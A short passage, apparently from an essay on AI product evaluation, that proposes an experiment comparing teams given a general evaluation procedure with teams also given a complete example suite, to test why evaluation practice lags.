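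Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by giving one group of teams a general procedure, such as the one on hamel.dev, and another group the same procedure plus a complete suite from a similar product. If the second group did much better, the shortage of public examples would be an important cause of the lag. If both groups learned to build good suites but still released products with known faults, better guides would not be enough.
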